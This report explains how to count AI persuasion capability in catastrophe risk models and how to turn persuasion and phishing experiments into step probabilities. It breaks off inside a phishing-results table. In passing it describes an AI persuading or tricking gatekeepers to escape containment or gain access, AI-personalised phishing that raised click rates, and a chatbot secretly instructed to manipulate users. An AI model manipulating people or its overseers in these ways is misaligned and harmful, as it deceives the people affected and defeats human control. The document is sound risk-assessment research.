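# Persuasion capability in models of AI catastrophe: how to count it, attribute risk to it and decide where to assess it

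## What a catastrophe model is and why persuasion is hard to place in one

A catastrophe model is a way of estimating the probability of a disaster that is too rare to estimate from past cases. The modeller breaks the disaster into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities. Engineers first did this on a large scale for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Since about 2025, researchers have built similar models for disasters that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause or make easier to cause, such as a cyberattack on essential infrastructure, an attack with a biological weapon, or people losing control of an AI system.

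Persuasion capability is an AI system's ability to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. It includes manipulation, persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Persuasion is hard to place in a model because it could contribute to many kinds of catastrophe. A sufficiently persuasive system could convince a laboratory employee to help a group that wants a pathogen, get a password from a company's help desk, or talk an official into giving the system more access. If separate teams model biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, all three may count persuasion, and anyone who adds up their totals will treat one capability as three unrelated dangers. The teams may also all leave it out, since each can reasonably consider it someone else's subject.

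### Risk and how to calculate it

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the nuclear industry's definition of risk to a 1981 article by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who reduced it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? To calculate risk, it helps to split likelihood into the frequency of the initiating event that starts the sequence (how often it happens in a year, say) and the probability that the rest of the sequence follows. Risk is the product of that frequency, that probability and the size of the harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, list the same factors in their account of the six-step method that the research organisation SaferAI has proposed for AI.

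A burglary is enough to show how this works. Suppose that a burglar tries a particular flat once every two years on average. On 10% of attempts the owner has left a window open. On 5% of attempts the neighbour who keeps the spare key will hand it to a man claiming to be the plumber. Once inside, the burglar still has to hope that the alarm fails, which it does 20% of the time, and if it fails he takes goods worth £4,000. (All of these figures are invented.)

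An analyst draws a fault tree by starting with an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and working back to its causes. The causes are joined by OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all are required. For example, if the top event is a successful theft, the burglar must get in AND the alarm must fail. The burglar can get in through the window OR with the key.

For the OR gate it is tempting to add 10% and 5%. That would count twice the attempts on which the window is open and the neighbour would also have given up the key. The safer way is to work out how often both routes stay shut and subtract from one:

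P(gets in) = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

The AND gate is a plain multiplication:

P(theft succeeds) = 0.145 × 0.20 = 0.029

So 2.9% of attempts succeed. At half an attempt a year, that is 0.0145 thefts a year, or about one every 69 years, with an expected loss of £58 a year. No actual year will cost £58. This matters a lot for catastrophes, because multiplying frequency by loss can give the same figure for a rare, enormous loss as for a frequent, small one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives a similar warning about its own results, which are a spectrum of possible outcomes with a range of frequencies for each.

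An event tree covers the same events in the other direction. The analyst starts from the attempted break-in and asks at each point whether the next barrier holds. Two questions (does the intruder get in, and if so, does the alarm fail?) give three endings: he never gets in (85.5%), he gets in and the alarm sounds (11.6%), or he gets in and the alarm stays silent (2.9%). The last figure matches the fault tree's. The event tree also shows the near miss, where he gets in but the alarm sounds. In a catastrophe model, a near miss may itself do serious damage. Analysts often combine the two methods, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for each barrier.

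Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, so learning what happened with the neighbour would not change the estimate for the alarm. Suppose instead that the alarm company will switch the alarm off for a caller who sounds like the owner. A persuasive burglar is then more likely to succeed with both the neighbour and the alarm company. If one burglar in five is persuasive, and the alarm fails 60% of the time for those burglars and 10% of the time for the others, it still fails 20% of the time on average. But 2.9% is now too low, because the burglars who get the key are disproportionately persuasive, and the alarm therefore fails for them more than 20% of the time. The burglar's persuasiveness is a common cause, which is a single condition that changes the probability of several steps together.

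A Bayesian network is a diagram suited to this situation. It has a node for each event or condition, and arrows from the influences to what they influence. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the states of the nodes that point to it. The smooth talker would get one node, with an arrow to the neighbour and another to the alarm. This makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. However, a network requires more numbers to be estimated, and Jackson and colleagues note that the tables can grow exponentially as it becomes more complex. They also note that a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as a neighbour who grows wary after the first false plumber. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) add in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the choice of arrows is itself a strong assumption and hard to validate.

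### Capability, hazard and harm

Jackson and colleagues call model capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A higher score on a persuasion test leads to harm only if someone uses the system, the target gives in, and giving in has consequences. Touzet and colleagues conclude that a capability score should be treated as an input to a risk model rather than as its result.

In this report, a capability is something an AI system can do. A hazard is the type of catastrophe being modelled, such as a biological attack. A pathway is one sequence of steps that leads to the hazard, and harm is the resulting damage, measured in deaths, money or another unit the modeller chooses. Other sources use these terms differently, and "hazard" varies the most. Touzet and colleagues use it to mean the source of the risk, which would make persuasion capability itself a hazard. In the Nuclear Regulatory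 Commission's backgrounder, it means the outcome to be prevented, which is close to the meaning used here.

Persuasion is an enabling step in such a model when it helps bring about a harm of another kind, as when the burglar talks the neighbour out of the key. The harm can also be the very thing a person is persuaded to do, as when the burglar phones the owner, poses as the owner's bank and talks him into transferring his savings. The large-scale equivalent of that call is standalone manipulation risk, which is severe harm that the change in beliefs or behaviour itself constitutes or directly causes.

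Touzet and colleagues happen to illustrate both. The top event in their example fault tree is a disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. Their example event tree starts with the release of a model that can devise a convincing phishing scheme (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access) and follows the consequences to a possible failure of the power grid.

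Persuasion as an enabling step and persuasion as a standalone risk call for different evidence. For an enabling step, the rest of the pathway limits what persuasion can add. A burglar who talks a neighbour into handing over the house key still fails if the alarm works. A modeller therefore needs to know who has to be persuaded, of what, and which barriers remain afterwards. For a standalone risk, there may be few barriers left to model, and the difficulty is in measuring the harm. It is much less clear how to measure the harm of several million people holding a false belief than how to count the victims of an epidemic.

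The boundary between a harm and an enabling step also depends on the choice of top event. A destabilised election is the harm if the model ends there, but an enabling step if the model continues to a seizure of power. Either choice is defensible, but adding the results of two models that choose differently counts the same persuasion campaign twice.

### From reactors to AI

Multiplying probabilities along a chain is older than the study that made it famous. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's operation at Hanford, where the company ran plutonium reactors for the US government, proposed examining each link in the "chain of events" behind a disaster separately and then combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic probabilities. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and their failure data did not suit the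 statistical method. According to Bartel, the people who could do the statistics also had little grasp of reactors, and the engineers understood the statistics no better. Experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held made a similar complaint about AI. They said that people who know a field such as cybersecurity in depth are scarce, and that people who also understand AI development are scarcer.

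Fault trees reached the nuclear industry in the 1960s from aerospace, where engineers had used them on the Minuteman missile. The first full-scale application was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No commercial reactor in the United States had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the accident rate from records of how often pumps and valves fail and how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. The team used event trees to lay out thousands of accident paths and fault trees to calculate how often each safety system would fail. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

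The team conceded that they could not prove they had covered every accident sequence, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. In January 1979 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent Congress a policy statement in which the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the peer review inadequate (Hendrie, 1979). The accident at Three Mile Island later that year restored the study's credibility, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, because Rasmussen's team had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. A model of how AI could cause a catastrophe may likewise be useful even when people have good reason to distrust the figures in its summary.

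Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had a map and no figures. Their top event is a global catastrophe that an artificial superintelligence causes, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold:

- AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- Somebody builds the AI that starts the process.
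- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nobody deters it.

They assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values highly uncertain. They also acknowledged uncertainty about the tree's structure. Several parts have a catch-all branch for causes nobody has thought of (putting a probability on such a branch is called adding a leak term), and two gates are labelled "AND/OR?" because it was unclear which was right. The choice of gate can change the result greatly. In the burglary example, joining the window and the key with AND instead of OR would cut the burglar's chance of getting in from 14.5% to 0.5%.

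Barrett and Baum mention persuasion by the AI only briefly, when they discuss containment. They list persuading or tricking the gatekeepers as one way a superintelligence could escape, alongside pretending to malfunction. They don't give it a separate branch, so anyone who put numbers on the tree would have to include it in a single figure for escape. Oddly, persuasion of the AI does have a place among the six conditions, because one of them is deterrence, which they define as persuading another agent that an action is against its own interest.

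Researchers began to quantify these models in the 2020s. SaferAI's researchers published their method in 2025 and applied it to AI-enabled cyberattacks, and another group proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when a cyber risk has crossed a threshold. This work is partly a response to regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them.

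Persuasion is hard to place in this newer work too. Jackson and colleagues list social engineering (getting access by deceiving people) among the capabilities that are advancing, and large-scale manipulation among the catastrophic risks. But their paper covers only cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats and parts of loss of control, so it includes manipulation as a means of attack but not as a catastrophe in its own right. They also note that cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of attackers' steps, MITRE ATT&CK, while harmful manipulation, CBRN and loss of control have no equivalent.

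Giving persuasion its proper weight in a catastrophe model therefore involves four tasks. The first is to find the steps where persuasion matters, including those that a modeller has left inside a broader node, as with the gatekeepers. The second is to put a number on each step, usually for its uplift, which is the change in the step's probability when an AI system is available compared with a stated baseline. The third is to combine these numbers in a way that accounts for the common cause. Most current models do not attempt this, since according to Jackson and colleagues they assume independence. The fourth is to decide how much of the total risk to attribute to persuasion. This is difficult because if an attack needs both a persuaded insider and a pathogen, removing either one prevents it, so the whole risk could be attributed to either.

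## Finding the steps at which persuasion matters

A modeller can look for persuasion by working backward from a catastrophe to the points where somebody has to be persuaded, or forward from a persuasive AI system to the harms it could lead to. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) mainly works backward, while *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) mainly works forward. Each approach can find uses of persuasion that the other is likely to miss.

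### Working back from the catastrophe

Murray and colleagues set out SaferAI's method in six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk domain.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate those factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI system can do, which in practice are mostly benchmark scores.
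5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, by simulation, into a range of values for the total risk.

The first two steps determine whether persuasion is included at all. In the first, the SaferAI team describe a scenario by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks their lists would give 560 combinations, so they discard the implausible ones and favour those with a historical record. This works well for persuasion in cybersecurity, where attackers have tricked people into revealing passwords for decades, but less well elsewhere. For example, an AI system that spends six months befriending a laboratory employee has no historical record, so a modeller who selects by precedent will probably drop that scenario. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards familiar scenarios but think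 it may be justified, because they look only twelve months ahead and expect novel scenarios to make up a fairly small part of the risk in that time.

In the second step, they build something close to a fault tree for each scenario. In one of their examples of an OR gate, an attacker gets into the target's systems either by social engineering, which involves persuasion, or by exploiting a vulnerability. If they had stopped one level higher, at "the attacker gets in", an expert would still have allowed for persuasion in their estimate, but readers of the model couldn't have told by how much. Barrett and Baum's model has this problem because it uses a single branch for a superintelligence's escape.

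Persuasion becomes visible, then, when the modeller splits a step at the point where it depends on a person. A workable procedure is:

1. Fix the top event, the period and the baseline.
2. For each step, ask whose decision it depends on. Does somebody have to agree, hand something over or fail to raise the alarm?
3. If so, ask whether there is a way past that person. If there is, put persuasion and the other route under an OR gate. If there isn't, make persuasion a required step under an AND gate.
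4. Ask whether the other route stays open after an attempt at persuasion fails.
5. Stop when an expert could put a number on every part.

The fourth question matters because people who see through a deception tend to be on their guard afterwards. Murray and colleagues use a separate gate, CHOICE, for routes that exclude each other. In their example, an attacker can get stolen data out through a covert network channel or an insider with a USB stick, but cannot switch after choosing one because of the risk of exposure.

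### Four places where persuasion can enter

For misuse of AI, the SaferAI method multiplies four factors: the number of actors who might attempt the attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Persuasion most obviously affects the probability of success, as when a caller talks a help desk into resetting a password. It can also affect the other three factors.

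Software can succeed more often than a human fraudster without being more persuasive, because it can make more attempts. A fraudster on the telephone can hold one conversation at a time, while software can hold thousands. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Touzet and colleagues point out that real attackers learn from their failures, so a model that treats phishing attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Targets can also learn, so a help desk that has just had ninety-nine strange calls may be harder to deceive on the hundredth.

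Persuasion can also increase the number of actors. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider whether AI would entice less sophisticated people to attack, and deception is one of the skills such people may lack. Someone who speaks the target's language badly, or who would lose their nerve on the phone, can have the system do the talking. A persuasive system might also persuade someone to become an attacker. Modellers can easily overlook this recruitment because it happens before the first event in most models.

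Finally, persuasion can make the harm worse after an attack has succeeded. Murray and colleagues give ransom size as an example of something AI might change, and a good negotiator could presumably get a larger ransom. In an epidemic, a campaign that persuaded people to refuse treatment would increase deaths even if it had played no part in releasing the pathogen.

Because the factors are multiplied, the total risk would slightly more than double if persuasion raised each of the four by 20% (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A modeller who looked only at the success rate would report a 20% increase. An increase in one factor may also raise another. Murray and colleagues note that more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to work, but their model leaves out this link.

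The four factors fit loss of control less neatly, because there is no attacker to count and, as Murray and colleagues observe, no baseline without AI. A modeller could treat copies of the system as the actors and each occasion on which a copy might seek more access as an attempt, but both numbers would be very hard to estimate.

### An invented model of three hazards

A small model with three hazards (a cyberattack, a biological attack and a loss of control) makes the rest of the arithmetic easier to follow. All of its figures are invented and are not estimates of the real probabilities.

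Let M be the event that persuasion works for whoever uses the AI system over some fixed period, such as a year. Its probability is 0.3. The user is an attacker in the first two hazards, while in the third the system persuades people on its own behalf.

For the cyberattack, c is the event that somebody is ready to attack and has everything except access. The attacker can get access through persuasion or through a technical route, t. For the biological attack, b covers everything the attack needs except the help of one person, who has to be persuaded, and the attack cannot go ahead without that person. For loss of control, l covers every condition except access, which the system can get through persuasion or by another route, s. All six basic events are independent.

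| Hazard | Structure | Inputs besides M = 0.3 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | c AND (M OR t) | c = 0.10, t = 0.5 | 0.10 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) | 0.065 |
| Biological attack | b AND M | b = 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Loss of control | l AND (M OR s) | l = 0.04, s = 0.25 | 0.04 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.75) | 0.019 |

An analyst can learn from a fault tree's structure before adding any numbers. Touzet and colleagues recommend fault trees partly because the trees help an analyst find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. This model has five: c with M, c with t, b with M, l with M, and l with s. Persuasion appears in three of them, including the only one that leads to a biological attack. But the biological attack is the least likely of the three hazards, so persuasion isn't necessarily most important there in absolute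 terms.

The choice of gate matters here, as it did in the burglary. The model uses an OR gate, which means that attackers can try both persuasion and the technical route. If a failed attempt at persuasion would put the target on guard, attackers would have to commit to one route. A sensible attacker would then pick the technical route, which works half the time, over persuasion, which works less than a third of the time. The probability of a cyberattack would be 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and persuasion would contribute nothing to it.

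The model also simplifies by letting persuasion affect only whether a step succeeds. The numbers of actors and attempts are included in c, b and l, and if persuasion recruited new attackers, c and b would no longer be independent of M. The model leaves out the size of harm, standalone manipulation risk and a leak term (Murray and colleagues also set theirs to zero, for simplicity). The three hazards are not independent of each other, even though the inputs are, because all three hazards depend on M.

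### How finely to split

A modeller could get the same figure for the cyberattack without mentioning persuasion, by asking an expert how likely an attacker who is ready to strike is to get in. If the expert said 0.65, multiplying by c would again give 0.065. If only the total mattered, the finer model would add work without any benefit.

Murray and colleagues give three reasons for dividing broad steps into narrower ones. Experts estimate a broad step less accurately because they must juggle many considerations at once. A narrow step is also easier to match to a test. An experiment on persuasion has some bearing on M but little on "the attacker gets in". Finally, a finer model can help people choose between defences. Training help desk staff might reduce M, while repairing software would reduce t, and people can't compare the two using a single figure of 0.65.

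However, splitting a step can make the estimate worse. Someone who judges the overall chance of getting in can draw on everything they know about break-ins, including methods they would never think to list. A modeller who lists the routes will miss some. If the cyberattack had a third route with a 20% chance of working, the probability of getting in would be 72%, and the two-route estimate would be too low.

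Experts estimating the same narrow step may also picture different things. For persuasion, one might picture a five-minute telephone call and another a friendship that lasts for months. Murray and colleagues warn that combining such estimates can give a result that matches no coherent scenario. This problem is especially likely to affect M because three hazards depend on it. A system might well talk a help-desk worker out of a password but fail to talk a microbiologist into helping with mass murder. A more realistic model would have a separate success rate for each target, with a common parent node for the system's general persuasiveness. It would need at least three numbers where the present model needs one.

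Those numbers take a lot of work to produce. For each factor, the SaferAI team ask every expert for estimates at about five levels of AI capability, and a single model can take up to a month of the experts' part-time work. They save some effort by not estimating uplift for cyberattack steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, because AI can make such a step at most about 1.18 times as likely to succeed (1 ÷ 0.85). The same reasoning suggests that a more persuasive caller changes very little if staff already give their passwords to almost anyone who asks, so modellers' time is better spent on steps where people currently refuse.

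Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert could estimate each part and until they have captured the different ways in which AI could affect the step. They also have rules for when to hold back:

- Leave out anything that would help the attacker but isn't necessary.
- Avoid splits after which different outcomes would lead to different attack paths.
- Leave out a step if an earlier step already covers the same way of failing.
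- Leave a step whole if choosing its parts would introduce more error than a single estimate would. This is usually the case when there are data on how often the step succeeds but not on how.

The third rule is easy to break with persuasion. If a modeller adds the step "the target believes the story" to the biological attack and gives it a probability of 0.8, the total falls from 0.006 to 0.0048, though nothing about the attack has changed. The estimate of 0.3 for M presumably already allowed for targets who don't believe the story, so the modeller has now counted their disbelief twice.

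The last rule can conflict with the aim of making persuasion visible. A company may know how often intruders get in but not how many of them used persuasion. By this rule the modeller should then leave the step undivided, which hides what persuasion contributes. It seems better to collect estimates for both the whole step and its parts, and compare them. If experts put the overall chance of getting in at 0.75 but the estimates for the parts combine to only 0.65, the experts probably have another route in mind, and the modeller can ask them what it is.

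This assumes that experts can recognise a reasonable probability for a step of this kind. Murray and colleagues tested this by sending one cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the written reasons. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but he was the only reviewer, and his field has plenty of incident reports. An expert on biological attacks would have far fewer cases to draw on when judging how often a laboratory employee can be talked into helping.

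### Working forward from the capability

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapt the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. They accept less detail on each pathway to cover more of them, because they argue that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more valuable than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

They begin with a taxonomy of what they call aspects, which fall into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows about risky subjects. Affordances are the tools, access and surroundings that allow it to act. Impact domains are the parts of individual life, society and the natural world that could suffer. The categories divide into ten groups and about sixty aspects. Below these come clusters of hazards and then individual hazards, to which assessors add their own.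 (Wisakanto and colleagues use "hazard" for any particular danger along a pathway, such as a system's getting round its safety guidelines, so their sense is wider than the one used here.)

None of the sixty aspects is called persuasion or manipulation. Judging by their names, the closest are:

- Psychosocial Navigation and Socio-cultural Actuation, which are capabilities but belong to different groups
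- Social Sciences, under domain knowledge
- Collective Psychology & Epistemics, under impact domains

The paper's examples place persuasion in still more categories. Wisakanto and colleagues list AI-driven spear-phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) under a cluster called Psychology and Cognitive Science. They mention social manipulation in connection with another aspect, Integrative Cognitive Orchestration, which is a kind of reasoning.

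This scattering usefully separates the system's skill in dealing with people from its knowledge of psychology, and both from the damage to what a society believes. The taxonomy can therefore treat persuasion both as an enabling step and as a standalone risk. But an assessor who works down the list will find parts of persuasion in at least five places and will have to notice that they belong together. The quicker versions of the assessment make this harder because they stop at the level of groups, and Psychosocial Navigation is just one part of the group Richness of Engagement, which also includes the ability to use several languages.

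For each aspect, assessors carry out a bottleneck analysis. They hold everything else fixed, suppose that the aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what harm becomes possible. In the invented model, the extreme case of setting M to 1 would raise the risk of the cyberattack from 0.065 to 0.10, of loss of control from 0.019 to 0.04 and of the biological attack from 0.006 to 0.02. The biological attack has the largest proportional increase, as expected, because it is the only hazard that can't happen without persuasion.

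Assessors also consider two kinds of failure, one where the system succeeds at something nobody wants and the other where it fails at something people do want. The second kind is useful for assessing persuasion because it covers harm that nobody intends. For example, a system that gives wrong medical advice convincingly could hurt many people without any attacker. The SaferAI method would be less likely to identify this risk because it starts by choosing an actor.

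The assessors then trace pathways in both directions, forward from a capability, an area of knowledge or an affordance, and backward from a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues' example of backward tracing starts with mass societal manipulation. This requires advanced psychological modelling, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. If the backward trace leads to a capability that nobody had linked to that harm, the forward analysis has a gap.

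Wisakanto and colleagues describe what happens between steps with a list of "propagation operators", which are ways a risk can spread or grow. Accumulation, for example, covers small harms that add up to a large one, and correlation covers harms that appear only when very many people use the same system. Both seem relevant to standalone manipulation. An assistant that nudged each user very slightly towards the same opinion might pass any test on a single conversation and still shift an election.

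For each scenario, the assessors choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card then shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum rather than an average so that lower-risk scenarios don't dilute a high-risk one.

The maximum doesn't show how many hazards a capability contributes to, so ten moderate scenarios that all depend on persuasion get the same headline as one. The bands are also wide. Suppose that better training halved M to 0.15 in the invented model. The probability of the cyberattack would fall to 0.0575, that of loss of control to 0.0145 and that of the biological attack to 0.003. If each likelihood band covered a factor of ten (1% to 10%, say, and 0.1% to 1%), all three hazards would stay in their original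 bands and the report card would not change. Wisakanto and colleagues had a good reason to choose wide bands, since a precise probability for an unprecedented event would be spurious. But wide bands make the report card a poor tool for measuring changes in persuasion.

### Using the two approaches together

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some breadth to make their scenarios detailed enough to be credible, and that this also kept them from estimating total risk. They describe the PRA framework's choice of scenarios as systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Wisakanto and colleagues concede that a thorough assessment takes substantial resources and that their analysis of any one pathway may be less detailed than a specialist's.

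The difference is clearest for standalone manipulation risk. Murray and colleagues believe that their method applies to harmful manipulation because it, too, involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, though, and the harm is often the hardest part of manipulation to measure. They also do not claim that the method works for risks that depend on effects cascading over time, which would seem to exclude a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Wisakanto and colleagues include erosion of trust as an example of a systemic pathway. But their method relies on assessors' judgement to place that risk in a coarse band, and their spreadsheet tool was still an early version in its first user tests when they published.

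A modeller who cares about persuasion can use the forward method to decide which trees to draw and the backward method to draw them. The forward scan would list the harms that could follow from each aspect that involves influencing people, including harms that no attacker intends. The modeller would then build a tree for each hazard, splitting steps where they depend on a person and giving persuasion the same name wherever it appears. The PRA tool lets whoever commissions an assessment define categories for the report card, so one could be "depends on persuasion". This would group the scattered scenarios but wouldn't combine their probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks for overlapping pathways, but leave standard ways of building them to future work.

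## Turning persuasion experiments into step probabilities

For each step that depends on persuasion, a modeller needs to estimate the probability that a particular kind of person will take a particular action when the persuader has an AI system, and the probability when the persuader has none. In the invented model's biological attack, the person might be a laboratory employee and the action would be helping with a crime that could kill a great many people. No ethics committee would let researchers test that, so they have measured easier outcomes, such as how far people move on an opinion scale, how much of a small bonus they give away, and whether they click on a link in an email. The modeller then has to work out how much of each result carries over to the step being modelled.

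### From opinions to actions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The team was mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. In the first two, AI moved people about 14 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and randomly chosen members of the public 4.7.

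To turn these figures into a step probability, a modeller needs to know how willing people were to act at the start and how willing they have to be before they act, because a 14-point shift in opinion is not a 14% chance that anyone acts. Suppose that willingness runs from 0 to 100 and follows a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, and that AI raises everyone's by 14 points. If people act once they pass 50, the share who act rises from 16% to 38%, a factor of 2.4. If they act only above 90, it rises from 0.13% to 1.1%, a factor of about 8.

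The same experiment is therefore compatible with very different uplifts. The demanding actions in a catastrophe model are in the tail of the curve, where the estimated uplift depends most on the shape the modeller has assumed. People probably also differ in how far they move. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly hostile to the proposal and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move. If people close to the threshold move less than average, the calculation above overstates the uplift. The team also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour.

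A change of mind also has to last as long as the pathway requires. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This decay hardly matters for a help-desk worker who resets a password during the call, but it matters much more for an employee who agrees to help with a plot and then has months to reconsider, unless the system keeps talking to them. The team did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

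The AI's lead also depended on how much and how fast it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An attacker posing as a colleague probably has to accept the same limits, because long, instant replies would look suspicious. For steps that involve impersonation, it seems safer to assume that AI matches a skilled human, and that the uplift comes from running thousands of such conversations at once.

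These opinion results are most useful for standalone manipulation risk, such as a campaign to sway voters through chatbots, where the change in opinion is nearly the harm itself. Even there, researchers paid participants to sit through a conversation that most voters would abandon. The results are very weak evidence of how often an insider would agree to commit a crime.

### Small stakes and awkward baselines

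In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action. An AI system and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the fundraisers' 6.6 pence. Much of the AI's advantage came from getting donors to give more. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, and that share is the more relevant figure for a fault tree, where a step either happens or doesn't.

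*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested a wider range of choices in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push one side and, in half of those chats, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. Afterwards, participants could use some or all of a small bonus to back their choice by donating to a campaign, investing it or paying for a trial of the supplement.

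The percentages below follow from the team's published participant counts. They compare the cards with the AI instructed to manipulate. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side.

| Subject | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: AI | Committed money: cards | Committed money: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12.1% | 14.7% |
| Investment | 35% | 65% | 52.1% | 62.3% |
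| Health | 46% | 55% | 9.7% | 11.0% |

The AI's lead over the cards was much larger for opinions than for money on every subject. For investment, the lead was 30 percentage points for opinions and 10 for money, and this was the only subject on which the difference in money was statistically significant. A modeller who used the opinion results to predict behaviour would overestimate the uplift, even though at most a few dollars were at stake.

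Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which can't be multiplied directly by a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For changing sides on investments, the odds ratio was 3.44, but the probability rose from 35% to 65%, a factor of only 1.85. Multiplying 35% by 3.44 would give an impossible probability of about 120%. The correct method is to convert the baseline to odds, multiply by the ratio, and convert the result back to a probability. For rare events, the two methods give nearly the same answer. The odds ratio for committing money to an investment was 1.52, and applying it to a baseline of 2% gives 3.0% either way. However, this calculation assumes that a ratio measured on people staking a dollar also holds for a rare and serious act, and nobody has shown that it does.

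Another difficulty is that the baseline cards were one-sided too, so the experiments measure what a conversation with AI adds to reading a slanted text. For most social engineering, the natural baseline is a human con artist, which these experiments don't include. The cards also varied in strength and worked unusually well for health, which may partly explain why the AI looks weakest there. When the AI in the health experiments had a side to push but no instructions to manipulate, it did worse than the cards at hardening the views of people who didn't already oppose that side (50% against 58%).

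A count of manipulative tactics in the AI's replies is a poor substitute for a success rate, although it is cheaper because it needs no human participants. In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

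Results also varied by subject and by country, with India differing most consistently from the other two. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, links it to the company's capability threshold for manipulation and cautions that behaviour in the experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. The study could help estimate the probability of a step in which a chatbot steers its own users towards a small financial or political choice, but not one in which an attacker uses AI to write messages to somebody else, because the team left that use out of scope.

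### Clicks on phishing emails

Phishing trials come closer to a step in a real attack, because the email arrives among the recipient's ordinary work and the click is something an attacker wants. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. For the personalised emails, AI models that an attacker could run on their own computers searched for each target's public information, wrote a profile and composed a message. A senior researcher also personalised 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

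| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

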